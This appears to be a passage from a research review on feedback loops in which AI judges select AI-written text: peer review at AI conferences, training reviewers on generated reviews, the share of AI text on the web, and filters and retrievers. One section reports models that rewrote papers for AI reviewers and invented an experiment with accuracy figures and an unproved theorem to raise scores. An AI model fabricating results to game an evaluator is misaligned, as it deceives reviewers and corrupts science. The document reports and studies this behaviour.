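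Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, added selection to a system of two models that train on each other's output. More selected data brings a single model's output closer to what the selector wants, but in the two-model system it can move the output further away.

In the main experiment, one image model's selector favoured warm colours and the other's favoured cool colours. Half of each model's training data was real, and half was selected output from both models in varying proportions. The researchers raised the selected share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. When at most 30% of that selected data came from the cool model, the warm model's pictures moved closer to its selector's preference. When more than 30% did, the pictures moved further away, because the extra data brought in too much of the opposite preference.

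Zhang and colleagues also describe how selection can backfire indirectly. A change in one model alters the other, whose output then alters the first, and this indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. In their worked example, selected data that should improve a text model makes it worse. However, with the numbers they chose, repeated retraining would move the two models away from the equilibrium they calculated, so the loop would never reach it. In a simulation that does settle, only the other model shows the reversal.

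Language-model selectors may rarely have conflicting preferences, since Żatuchin and Soumik both found preferences that judges shared. If selectors favor the same style, exchanging data between models should spread it. This is an inference from separate results, because no experiment here combined several models with language-model judges.

### What differs in frontier training

Frontier developers do not keep the same judge for many rounds. In the two-style example, if one judge preferred A 60% of the time and the next preferred B 60% of the time, the shares would return to 50–50. If both judges preferred the same style, its share would keep growing.

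Vu and colleagues examined the published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers also mix old data with new text from the web. They consider it most realistic to assume that developers accumulate data and train on a sample of it. The last row of the table comes closest to this, but developers mostly keep the real shares of human, synthetic and selected text secret. A safe proportion of synthetic data can't be derived from theory either, because the upper limit depends on the task, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

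The text in the human share also has to be written by people. If a developer fills that share with new web pages on which style A is as common as in the model's own output, the share slows the drift but no longer limits how far the drift goes. How much this matters depends on how much of the web AI has written. The same problem arises for reviewing models trained on reviews that other models helped to write.

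A program can check some answers, such as code, and it rewards working code equally in either style. Selection can therefore improve code without changing its style much. But a habit the model learns from a judge on other kinds of request can still spread to code, as the goblin habit in OpenAI's models spread beyond one personality.

The theory also assumes that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly and that the next round of training starts from that model. Developers often restart from an earlier pretrained model instead, and when Roe and colleagues tested this, traits mostly held steady or faded. Judges also compare answers to the same request rather than choosing among all possible texts at once, so a chatbot would not end up with a single answer to everything. A more realistic danger is that its answers to each request become alike, in whatever style the judge prefers.

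For these reasons, the theory is more useful for predicting the direction of a loop's effect than for predicting how many rounds it takes. The experiments with selection used small language models, such as SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the judges were mostly classifiers and simple formulas. A more direct test would have a language model judge two styles that people find equally useful, keep the share of human-written text fixed, and measure how common each style is after every round.

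## Peer review with AI on both sides

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and the reviews help decide which papers get in. Some authors now write with language models and some reviewers use them too, so peer review can contain the loop's first three links: writing, scoring and selection. It may also contain the fourth, learning, because published reviews can end up in the training data of later models. The machine-learning conference ICLR posts submissions and reviews online, even for rejected papers, which makes its peer review unusually easy to study.

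### How many reviews came from a model

At ICLR 2026, 19,490 papers received 75,800 reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the reviews with software from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. The software sorts reviews into five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It put 15,899 reviews (21%) in the last category and found some AI involvement in more than half. It found less AI text in the papers, classing 61% of them as mostly human-written and 9% as containing more AI text than human text.

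To check for false alarms, Pangram ran the same software on reviews from ICLR 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. It classed none of them as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited with AI, so people probably wrote few of the 15,899 reviews without any AI. But the 2022 reviews contained no AI editing, so this test can't show how often the software misclassifies a heavily edited human review as fully generated. That distinction matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model for spelling and grammar but not to write the whole review. The software also can't identify whose opinion a review expresses, since a reviewer may read the paper, decide on a score and have a model turn a few notes into prose.

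Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, checked Pangram's labels against complaints from authors. Among 159,775 author comments, they found 58 that accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated and only 2 as fully human. The complaints may not be independent evidence, though, because Pangram had put its results online and some authors could have looked up a review before complaining about it.

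ICLR responded the day after Pangram published its analysis. The organisers said they would use detectors only to find suspicious papers and reviews for area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee reviewing) to check. Because detectors make mistakes, the organisers would act against a paper only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references. Reviewers who posted false claims or invented references risked having their own papers rejected. Under these rules, a generic AI review with no obvious errors would probably have counted like any other.

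### A simulated conference

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference to test whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. It used 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had DeepSeek's models write competing papers from the same keywords. A DeepSeek model then played every role in the review. Three reviewers scored each paper, the authors replied, the reviewers revised their scores, and an area chair summed up. Papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10 counted as accepted.

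The AI paper scored higher in 66% of the same-topic comparisons and the human paper in 26%, with 8% ties. The AI papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. Many papers scored near the acceptance threshold, so this small difference meant that 78% of the AI papers were accepted, against 49% of the human ones. The AI papers also did better than the human ones when GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 reviewed them.

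Running experiments would have taken too long, so the model predicted the AI papers' results. This gave those papers an advantage, because real experiments often produce untidy results, whereas a model can predict results that support its own idea. The reviewers may have rewarded some AI papers for clean but imaginary findings rather than because they preferred AI writing.

Human annotators leaned the other way, choosing the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3% of the time in 15 pairs. However, Li and colleagues had selected the pairs with the largest gaps between the AI reviewers' scores, where random scoring errors are especially likely to have favoured the AI paper. People and AI reviewers would therefore probably disagree less across all 100 pairs.

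Another experiment in the study came closer to isolating style. A model polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing while keeping the content. The AI reviewers' scores rose with the share of text polished. The average score went from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. This 0.25-point gain is almost as large as the original gap between AI and human papers (0.28), so style alone might account for most of that gap. No human reviewers scored the polished papers, some of which may have become easier to read.

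The simulation also sent rejected papers back to be revised using the AI reviews. After two revisions, all the AI papers had been accepted. After five, 5% of the human papers were still rejected, including one that the real ICLR had accepted in 2024. Li and colleagues noticed that the human papers with low scores were often about risks, bias or limitations. Human papers tended to score lower the more negative keywords their abstracts contained, while AI papers that covered similar subjects in a positive tone scored well. This is only a correlation, but authors who noticed it would have a reason to describe problems more positively.

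### Leniency towards weak papers

Real submissions don't come in matched pairs, which makes favouritism harder to measure. For *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model, and called a text AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. By this measure, about 27% of the reviews and 3% of the papers at ICLR 2025 were AI-assisted.

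The table shows the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

Scores were higher in AI-assisted reviews than in human reviews for both AI-assisted and human-written papers, but the increase appeared to be 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. When Sharma and colleagues controlled for subject area, the difference was 0.376 points (95% interval 0.221 to 0.532). This looks like a preference for AI writing.

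But the four averages come from different sets of papers, so the AI-assisted papers that received AI-assisted reviews may have been better than those that received human reviews. To rule this out, the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AI-assisted reviews were 0.340 points higher than the human ones if the paper was AI-assisted and 0.244 points higher if it was not. The extra increase for AI-assisted papers was therefore 0.096 points, about a quarter of the first estimate, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

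Leniency towards weak papers can explain what remains. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of quality and compared the other reviews. When the set-aside rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For better papers, there was almost no difference. In the published counts, 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in this weakest group, compared with 28% of the human papers.

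Suppose AI-assisted reviewers add 0.45 points to every paper in the weakest group, whether AI-assisted or human, and nothing to other papers. AI-assisted papers then gain 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.23 points on average, and human papers gain 0.28 × 0.45 = 0.13. The difference of about 0.1 is close to the remaining 0.096, even though these reviewers treat equally weak papers the same.

One result fits this explanation less well. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the first analysis within each quality group, AI-assisted papers of middling quality still gained a statistically significant 0.5 points or so extra. But that analysis compares different papers, and grouping them by a single review is too rough to ensure that the papers in a group are equally good. Comparing reviews of the same paper showed no significant effect in any group, though with only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers in each, this test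 could easily have missed a moderate effect. The data make strong favouritism unlikely but don't rule out weak favouritism.

To see how a model behaves without a human reviewer, the researchers had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It rated almost everything between 6 and 7. It scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and human papers 1.62 points higher, so it appeared to favor AI-assisted papers by 0.625 points. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 without reading it would produce the same pattern, because people rate AI-assisted papers lower on average, which leaves a larger gap between their ratings and 6.5. Among accepted papers, where people rate both kinds about equally, GPT-4o did not favor AI-assisted papers.

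This also explains a result that surprised Emi. At ICLR 2026, papers with more AI text received lower scores, which Emi presents as the opposite of earlier evidence that models prefer their own writing. In the table above, AI-assisted papers also scored lower with both kinds of reviewer. A reviewer can like a paper's style and still give it a low score for weak research. To detect a preference for the style, researchers have to hold the content constant, as in Laurito and colleagues' study of product descriptions and the polishing experiment on papers. Emi's averages compare different papers and come mostly from reviews that were not fully AI-generated.

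Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting the model judge the paper. Some probably were, but most of the AI-assisted reviewers in the earlier data can't have been, since their ratings of human papers were only about a quarter of a point higher than other people's, whereas GPT-4o's were 1.62 points higher. Perhaps reviewers who are in a hurry, or generous by nature, are also more likely to use a model.

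The area chairs' decisions offer some support for this. About 49% of the summaries area chairs wrote at ICLR 2025 showed substantial AI use. Given the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the summary was AI-assisted. When GPT-4o made the decisions alone from the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted 19%, while the area chairs had accepted 47%. The model's verdicts therefore can't explain why area chairs who used AI were more generous.

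ICML 2026 made AI-assisted reviews of AI-assisted papers more likely. Authors and reviewers each declared whether they accepted the use of language models, and the conference matched them accordingly. Sharma and colleagues warn that such matching would amplify any favouritism that exists. The rule was also hard to enforce. According to Baumann and colleagues, ICML used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use a model but used one anyway. It flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

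### What AI reviews add

A conference collects several reviews of each paper partly because different people notice different things. Baumann and colleagues used an embedding model to test whether AI reviews are more alike than other reviews. At ICLR 2026, the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The AI reviews were also longer, averaging 507 words compared with 424, which explained part of the gap. Among reviews of similar length, the averages were 0.480 and 0.471.

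The gap was larger in an experiment in which GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 60 papers with the same instructions. The average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for the models and 0.811 for people. For the weaknesses and questions alone, which contain most of the criticism, the figures were 0.835 and 0.658. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers. Real reviewers use many models and prompts, which probably adds variety. In a sample of 2,000 AI-generated reviews from the conference itself, no phrase of six or more words appeared in more than 0.8%.

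Similar reviews could still be accurate, so Baumann and colleagues also tested how well the scores predicted which papers ICLR accepted. They measured this with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every accepted paper outscored every rejected one. On 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710.

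Two features of the data exaggerate this difference. Most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. Among papers with at least two of each, the AUCs were 0.798 and 0.751, which more than halves the gap. The AUC also measures influence as well as accuracy, because the area chairs saw the reviews before they decided. If the chairs gave less weight to reviews that looked AI-generated, those scores would predict the decisions less well even if they were just as accurate.

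The models compare better with human reviewers on correlations between individual scores. In the 60-paper experiment, AI scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.15), but human reviewers' scores correlated about as weakly with one another (0.14), so one AI reviewer predicted a person's score about as well as another person did. GPT-5.1 did somewhat better, at 0.26. The two models agreed with each other far more (0.49), which suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less new information than a second person would. These figures are rough because the sample was only 60 papers.

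Models have also done poorly at judging research that nobody has carried out yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so a general preference for AI writing could not favor either one. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and saw a clear difference. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the results for all the other models were within the range that guessing could produce.

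The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank them reliably, but it did reveal some of their mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question.

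A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had put in enough time or effort to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. More reasoning did help Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general agent tests but scored near chance on the research proposals. A conference or funder that used either model to choose between such proposals would be choosing almost at random.

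A model has more to check when it reviews a finished paper, and the case for AI is better there. In 2026, AAAI, another large AI conference, published a fully AI-generated review alongside the human ones and surveyed participants. Baumann and colleagues report that respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. Respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. The trial's organisers concluded that AI and human reviews were "complementary rather than interchangeable".

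ICLR 2025 used AI in a more limited way, having a model comment on the reviews instead of the papers. The experiment covered more than 20,000 reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. According to Li and colleagues, the feedback made reviews clearer and easier for authors to act on. The reviewers still chose the scores, so a model's preferences could affect the decision only by changing a person's mind. NeurIPS 2026 designed an experiment that could measure such an effect by randomly assigning volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs then rated the reviews without knowing which group they came from.

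### Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer

Authors who expect an AI reviewer can ask another model what kind of paper would score well. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the full text of a paper and an AI review of it, and told it to rewrite the paper for a higher score. The model had no new experiments to draw on. The researchers did this for 60 papers, using four versions of the instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. The AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper.

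Much of the change was in style. The rewritten papers used more words such as "robust" and "strong", but also more cautious ones such as "may" and "suggests". When the researchers read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they also found invented content. One rewrite added an experiment that never took place, with accuracy figures, and another added a theorem without a proof. The 0.45-point gain therefore reflects both the AI reviewers' preference for the new style and their failure to notice fabrication. The polishing experiment in *LLM-REVal*, which kept the content the same, gives a better estimate of the effect of style. Human reviewers didn't score the rewritten papers, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain under human review.

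The rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions from 0.497 to 0.529. This feedback loop doesn't require retraining a model, because authors see which version scores higher, submit it, and perhaps write their next paper the same way from the start. Baumann and colleagues predict that scientific writing would converge on whatever AI reviewers reward. But the experiment covers only one round of rewriting, and nobody has shown that ICLR's authors are changing their writing to suit AI reviewers.

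### Training reviewers on generated reviews

The loop can also run through the reviewers, if a reviewing model learns from an earlier model's reviews. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, published in September 2026, tests this. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, then had it review the papers from 2024. Next they trained four copies of this model, each on the same number of 2024 reviews. The model had generated 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of these reviews, and the rest were the conference's official ones. All four copies then reviewed the same 2,000 papers, which were kept out of the training data.

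They measured the variety of ratings by entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of reviews that give rating i. If a reviewer used four ratings equally often, the entropy would be 2, and if it gave every paper the same rating, the entropy would be 0. The table shows the results. The third and fourth rows measure how much three reviews of the same paper differ from one another and how widely reviews of different papers are spread.

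| Share of generated reviews in training | 0% | 33% | 66% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of ratings | 2.31 | 2.14 | below 2.31 | 2.18 |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| Spread of reviews across papers | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.579 |

The fall in entropy from 2.31 to 2.18 is like going from 5.0 equally common ratings to 4.5. Most of this narrowing came with the first third of generated reviews, and adding more did not narrow the ratings further. Reviews of the same paper, by contrast, became steadily more alike. Their variety fell by about 11% in total, while the spread across papers fell by about 5%.

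The narrowing favored weak papers. The model gave a 3 to 20.1% of papers when trained only on official reviews, but to 11.2% when trained only on generated ones. Where an official reviewer had given a 3, the share of the model's ratings that were 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%. One round of training on generated reviews strengthened the same leniency towards weak papers that Sharma and colleagues found in AI-assisted reviews.

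A second round tested whether the effect builds up. It started from two of the models, one trained with no generated reviews and one with 33%. Each model generated new reviews, and its successors trained on different mixtures of these and official reviews. When the mixture included generated reviews, the 33% model's successors wrote less varied reviews of the same paper than the other model's successors did. Variation was 3.0% lower when generated reviews made up 33% of the mixture, 5.1% lower at 66% and 7.9% lower at 100%. When the mixture contained only official reviews, the two groups were about equally varied. One round of official reviews was therefore enough to reverse most of the earlier loss of variety, much as human text limits drift in the mathematical models of repeated retraining.

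The researchers also tried to repair the 100% model without retraining it. For 500 papers, they compared the model's internal activations on an official review and on its own review of the same paper. They averaged the differences and added a quarter of the result to the activations while the model wrote. This recovered about 44% of the lost agreement with official ratings, 13% of the lost entropy and 19% of the lost spread across papers. But reviews of the same paper became even more alike, and the measured difference between them fell from 0.142 to 0.132. Adding the same correction to every review can move the model's average towards human reviews, but it doesn't make the model raise different points each time.

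The paper calls the effect "scientific-judgment collapse", a strong name for changes of 5% to 11% in one small model. Its measures of variety may reflect wording more than judgement, and more varied reviews are not necessarily better. No judge selected the generated reviews, though a filter removed malformed ones. The experiment therefore shows what a reviewer loses by learning from a model, as in research on model collapse, but not whether selecting reviews that an AI judge rates highly would increase that loss.

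Real training data could have a larger effect than the data in the experiment. The experiment's generated reviews came from a model trained on years of human reviews and were fairly varied. General-purpose models, which are closer to what reviewers use, were much more repetitive on the same 2,000 papers. Reviews of the same paper differed by 0.075 for the original Llama model and 0.048 for Qwen3.6, compared with 0.142 for the most affected model in the experiment. If Pangram's estimate is right, a developer who trains on the official ICLR 2026 reviews will include about 21% generated text even without adding any.

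## AI-written web pages and the AI filters that choose training text

Peer reviews make up a tiny part of what language models learn from. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, much of it through Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has copied billions of pages since 2008. AI-written pages can therefore reach later models even if no developer means to use synthetic data. How many do depends on how much of the web is AI-written and on how developers filter it. Many of these filters are now language models themselves.

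### How much of the web is AI-written

Recent estimates of the AI-written share of web content range from 10% to 50%, largely because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled from all pages in Common Crawl's snapshots, including pages from before ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published websites in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (Graphite, a marketing agency, May 2026) covers only articles with a publication date. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites as mostly machine-written or not.

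| Study | Sample | Detector and its errors | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on English text; corrected for false alarms and misses | 24% of all pages in August 2026, 33% of English-only pages |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram; about 1% false alarms, uncorrected | 10% of all pages in July 2026, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
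| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3; no errors above 50 words in the researchers' own small test | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 dated English articles, 2020–2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks; 1.4–1.8% false alarms, 0.1–2% misses | 50% of articles from early 2026 |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites with at least 15 pages of prose | Binoculars; 0.12% false alarms, 1.5–2.6% misses for older models and far more for new ones | 21% of sites first archived in early 2026 |

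The first three studies also count human text that a model has edited. None of the five studies measures what people read. The shares for whole crawls come closest to the raw material for training, while the shares for new pages suggest how later crawls will change. This difference may also explain why the trends appear to conflict. Graphite's share has stayed near 50% since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. If half of all new articles are AI-written, the share in the whole crawl will keep rising for years as new pages replace old ones.

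The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. A standard correction for detector errors is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Open Pangram detected 72% of AI-written text on one benchmark. At that rate, with 1% false alarms and 10% of pages flagged, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI-written pages. That seems unlikely, because the Pew Research Center, which published the lower estimate, also ran 62,370 of the pages it studied through Pangram's more accurate commercial detector and got similar totals.

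Visokay and colleagues kept only a page's main text and left out pages with little main text, whereas Pew used all the text on the page, which can include menus and footers. This difference could explain part of the gap. The higher estimate also depends on a large correction. At the threshold that Visokay and colleagues chose, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Binoculars, their second detector, did little better than chance on web pages. They confirmed the false alarms with a newer commercial detector, which flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. They did not run it on recent pages, which would have allowed them to test the 24% estimate directly. For now, the share for English pages could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

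Even at the lower figures, AI text on the web makes web text less effective at limiting a feedback loop. In the earlier two-style example, a judge picked style A 60% of the time, a quarter of each round's training text was human, and A settled at 72%. If that quarter comes from the web and 24% of it is AI text with the same mix of styles as the model's own output, A settles at 76%. If half of it is AI text, A settles at 82%.

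AI text is also unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked domains and 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones. Their estimates are 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. A developer who prefers universities and well-known sites would therefore collect less AI text than one who samples the crawl at random.

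### How a model chooses pretraining text

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) distinguishes between filters that follow simple rules, such as dropping pages with fewer than three sentences, and filters that use a model to estimate quality. Simple rules remove junk but let fluent AI text through. He and Govindan applied the rules of Dolma, an open training dataset, before they classified any site, so pages from the 21% of sites in the table had already passed a training-data filter.

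FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), made filtering by a language model popular. Its developers started with 15 trillion tokens of web text and proceeded in three steps:

1. **Score a sample.** Llama 3 70B rated about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for how useful they would be in teaching schoolchildren.
2. **Train a classifier.** A much smaller model learned to predict these ratings, which made it affordable to score the whole collection.
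3. **Apply a threshold.** The developers dropped every page with a predicted score below 3.

About 1.3 trillion tokens remained, less than a tenth of the original. Models trained on them did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the full collection, so the scores do measure something useful.

The filters may also favour AI text. A filter would probably keep a page that explains why starch hardens in the cold and reject a baker's funny story about a ruined loaf. A chatbot asked to write about stale bread will usually produce the explanation, so the filter could keep a larger share of AI pages than of human ones without responding to AI authorship. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the AI explanation teaches as much as a human one with the same score.

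*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) instead defines high-quality text as human-written, continuous English, but it uses a language model to identify such text, and a model may mistake fluent AI prose for human writing.

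Very few experiments have tested directly whether pretraining filters favour AI text. The closest, *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used human YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and comments that 35 language models wrote on the same videos. The researchers joined comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and put them through a typical series of filters, which removed duplicates, unreadable text and text with unusual perplexity.

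The filters kept the most from the human comments and from a varied AI set, in which several models each wrote about a different aspect of the video. They removed more of the comments from single models, which were more repetitive, so they did not favour AI text in general. A classifier for educational value gave all the sets similar scores. On a separate measure of document quality, AI comments without assigned aspects clustered in the middle, while human comments were more spread out.

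This is weak evidence about web pages because comments score low for educational value whoever writes them, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. A better test would give a filter two versions of the same page, one written by a human and one by AI. He and Govindan already have suitable material. They took 1,172 sites archived in 2014 and had models write new body text from short descriptions of the pages. Running both versions through FineWeb-Edu's classifier would show which one scores higher.

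### Rewriting pages instead of discarding them

Some newer pipelines use a model to improve poor pages. *Recycling the Web* (2025) prompts a language model to write better versions of documents that a filter has discarded. It also describes an earlier method that paraphrases lower-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting can work better than filtering. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), the researchers first used a language model to score code and kept only the better samples. This improved results on two programming tests by less than 1 point over a conventional code checker. Having the model rewrite the code took 22% more computing power than scoring it, but the gains were much larger, so they dropped the scoring step.

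Rewriting web pages with a model contributes more to a feedback loop than a filter's mild preference for AI text. Suppose a developer keeps the best 10% of a crawl and rewrites another 10%. Half of the resulting training text is then in a model's words, even if people wrote every page in the crawl. The facts still come from people, and rewriting may save rare information that a filter would have discarded. But it also replaces the original phrasing, removing much of what could have counterbalanced the model's style. If the developer also uses a model to select the best rewrites, writing, scoring, selection and learning all take place in one pipeline. Estimates of AI text on the web don't include these rewrites, and developers of leading commercial models rarely publish what share of their training text is rewritten.

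### AI search as a second selector

Search engines also choose between human and AI-written pages, which affects what people read and what publishers produce. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports a February 2026 survey in which 60% of US adults said they ever read the AI summaries above search results.

A system that answers questions from the web often begins with a model called a retriever. The retriever represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers, then picks the passages closest to the question. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that common retrievers ranked model-written passages above human-written ones with similar meaning, a tendency they called source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) attributed this bias to the low perplexity of model text. Wataoka and colleagues gave a similar explanation for bias in language-model judges.

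Later work found that the bias depends on how developers train the retriever. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers on matching human and AI versions of two collections. Before training on labelled examples, the retrievers had no consistent preference for AI text. Training on MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions and passages, shifted their rankings towards AI text. Training on AI-written text produced a strong preference for it, which is the step in the feedback loop where a search system learns from AI content.

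The MS MARCO result shows that the preference can arise without any AI text in the training data. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that if the passages labelled relevant tend to share surface features, such as tidier prose, a retriever can learn to use those features as a shortcut. AI text with the same features then ranks higher, whether or not it answers the question better.

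A language model that reads the retrieved passages may be less affected. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Fact-Centric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had models rate how suitable human and AI passages were for answering a question, and then answer questions from pairs of passages. They found no significant self-preference, and factual accuracy strongly influenced the answers. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that models strongly preferred their own passages, so the result may depend on the models and on how the passages differ. Neither experiment covers the earlier step, in which a retriever chooses the passages the model sees.

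AI search engines seem to agree on what makes a good page. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, derived rules describing which content three engines preferred, and found that 79% to 84% of the preferences were shared. A publisher could therefore rewrite a page once to suit all three. This fits the evidence that AI judges have similar preferences, but engines could all prefer clear or complete pages without preferring AI-written ones.

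Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search engines cite AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions on politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through the AI-text detector Pangram, which classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

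These figures are probably too low. Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages that the engines cited, about 23% of all cited pages would be AI-written, close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the web as a whole. So the engines cite plenty of AI text, but there is no sign that they favour it overall. To test for a preference, researchers would need to know which other pages each engine could have cited for the same question.

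Ordinary search results look similar. In 2025, He and Govindan sent 10,000 how-to questions to Bing, and for 44% of them the first ten results included at least one mostly machine-written site. These sites ranked about as high as others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the rest. But Graphite reports from a separate study that AI-written articles rarely appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suspects that this is why the AI-written share of new articles stopped growing.

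A publisher can profit from AI text without a ranking advantage, because a page that costs almost nothing to make can pay for itself with very few visits. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of the mostly machine-written sites in Common Crawl and 60% of the others. One network of 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life had published more than 290,000 posts, and all 18 sites sent their advertising income to the same account.

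### Whether people now write like models

The web's language has changed since 2022. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written ones, and about twice as positive in tone. In months with more AI text, the whole sample was more uniform in meaning and more positive. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and similarity of style, though their measure compared only short sequences of letters.

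Such changes could come entirely from AI-written pages. They would matter more for a feedback loop if people had also begun to write like models, because even entirely human text would then do less to counter a model's style. In the two-style example, with a quarter of the training text human and no hidden AI pages, style A's long-run share would rise from 72% to 78% if people used it 60% of the time instead of 50%. This would happen even with a perfect record of who wrote each page.

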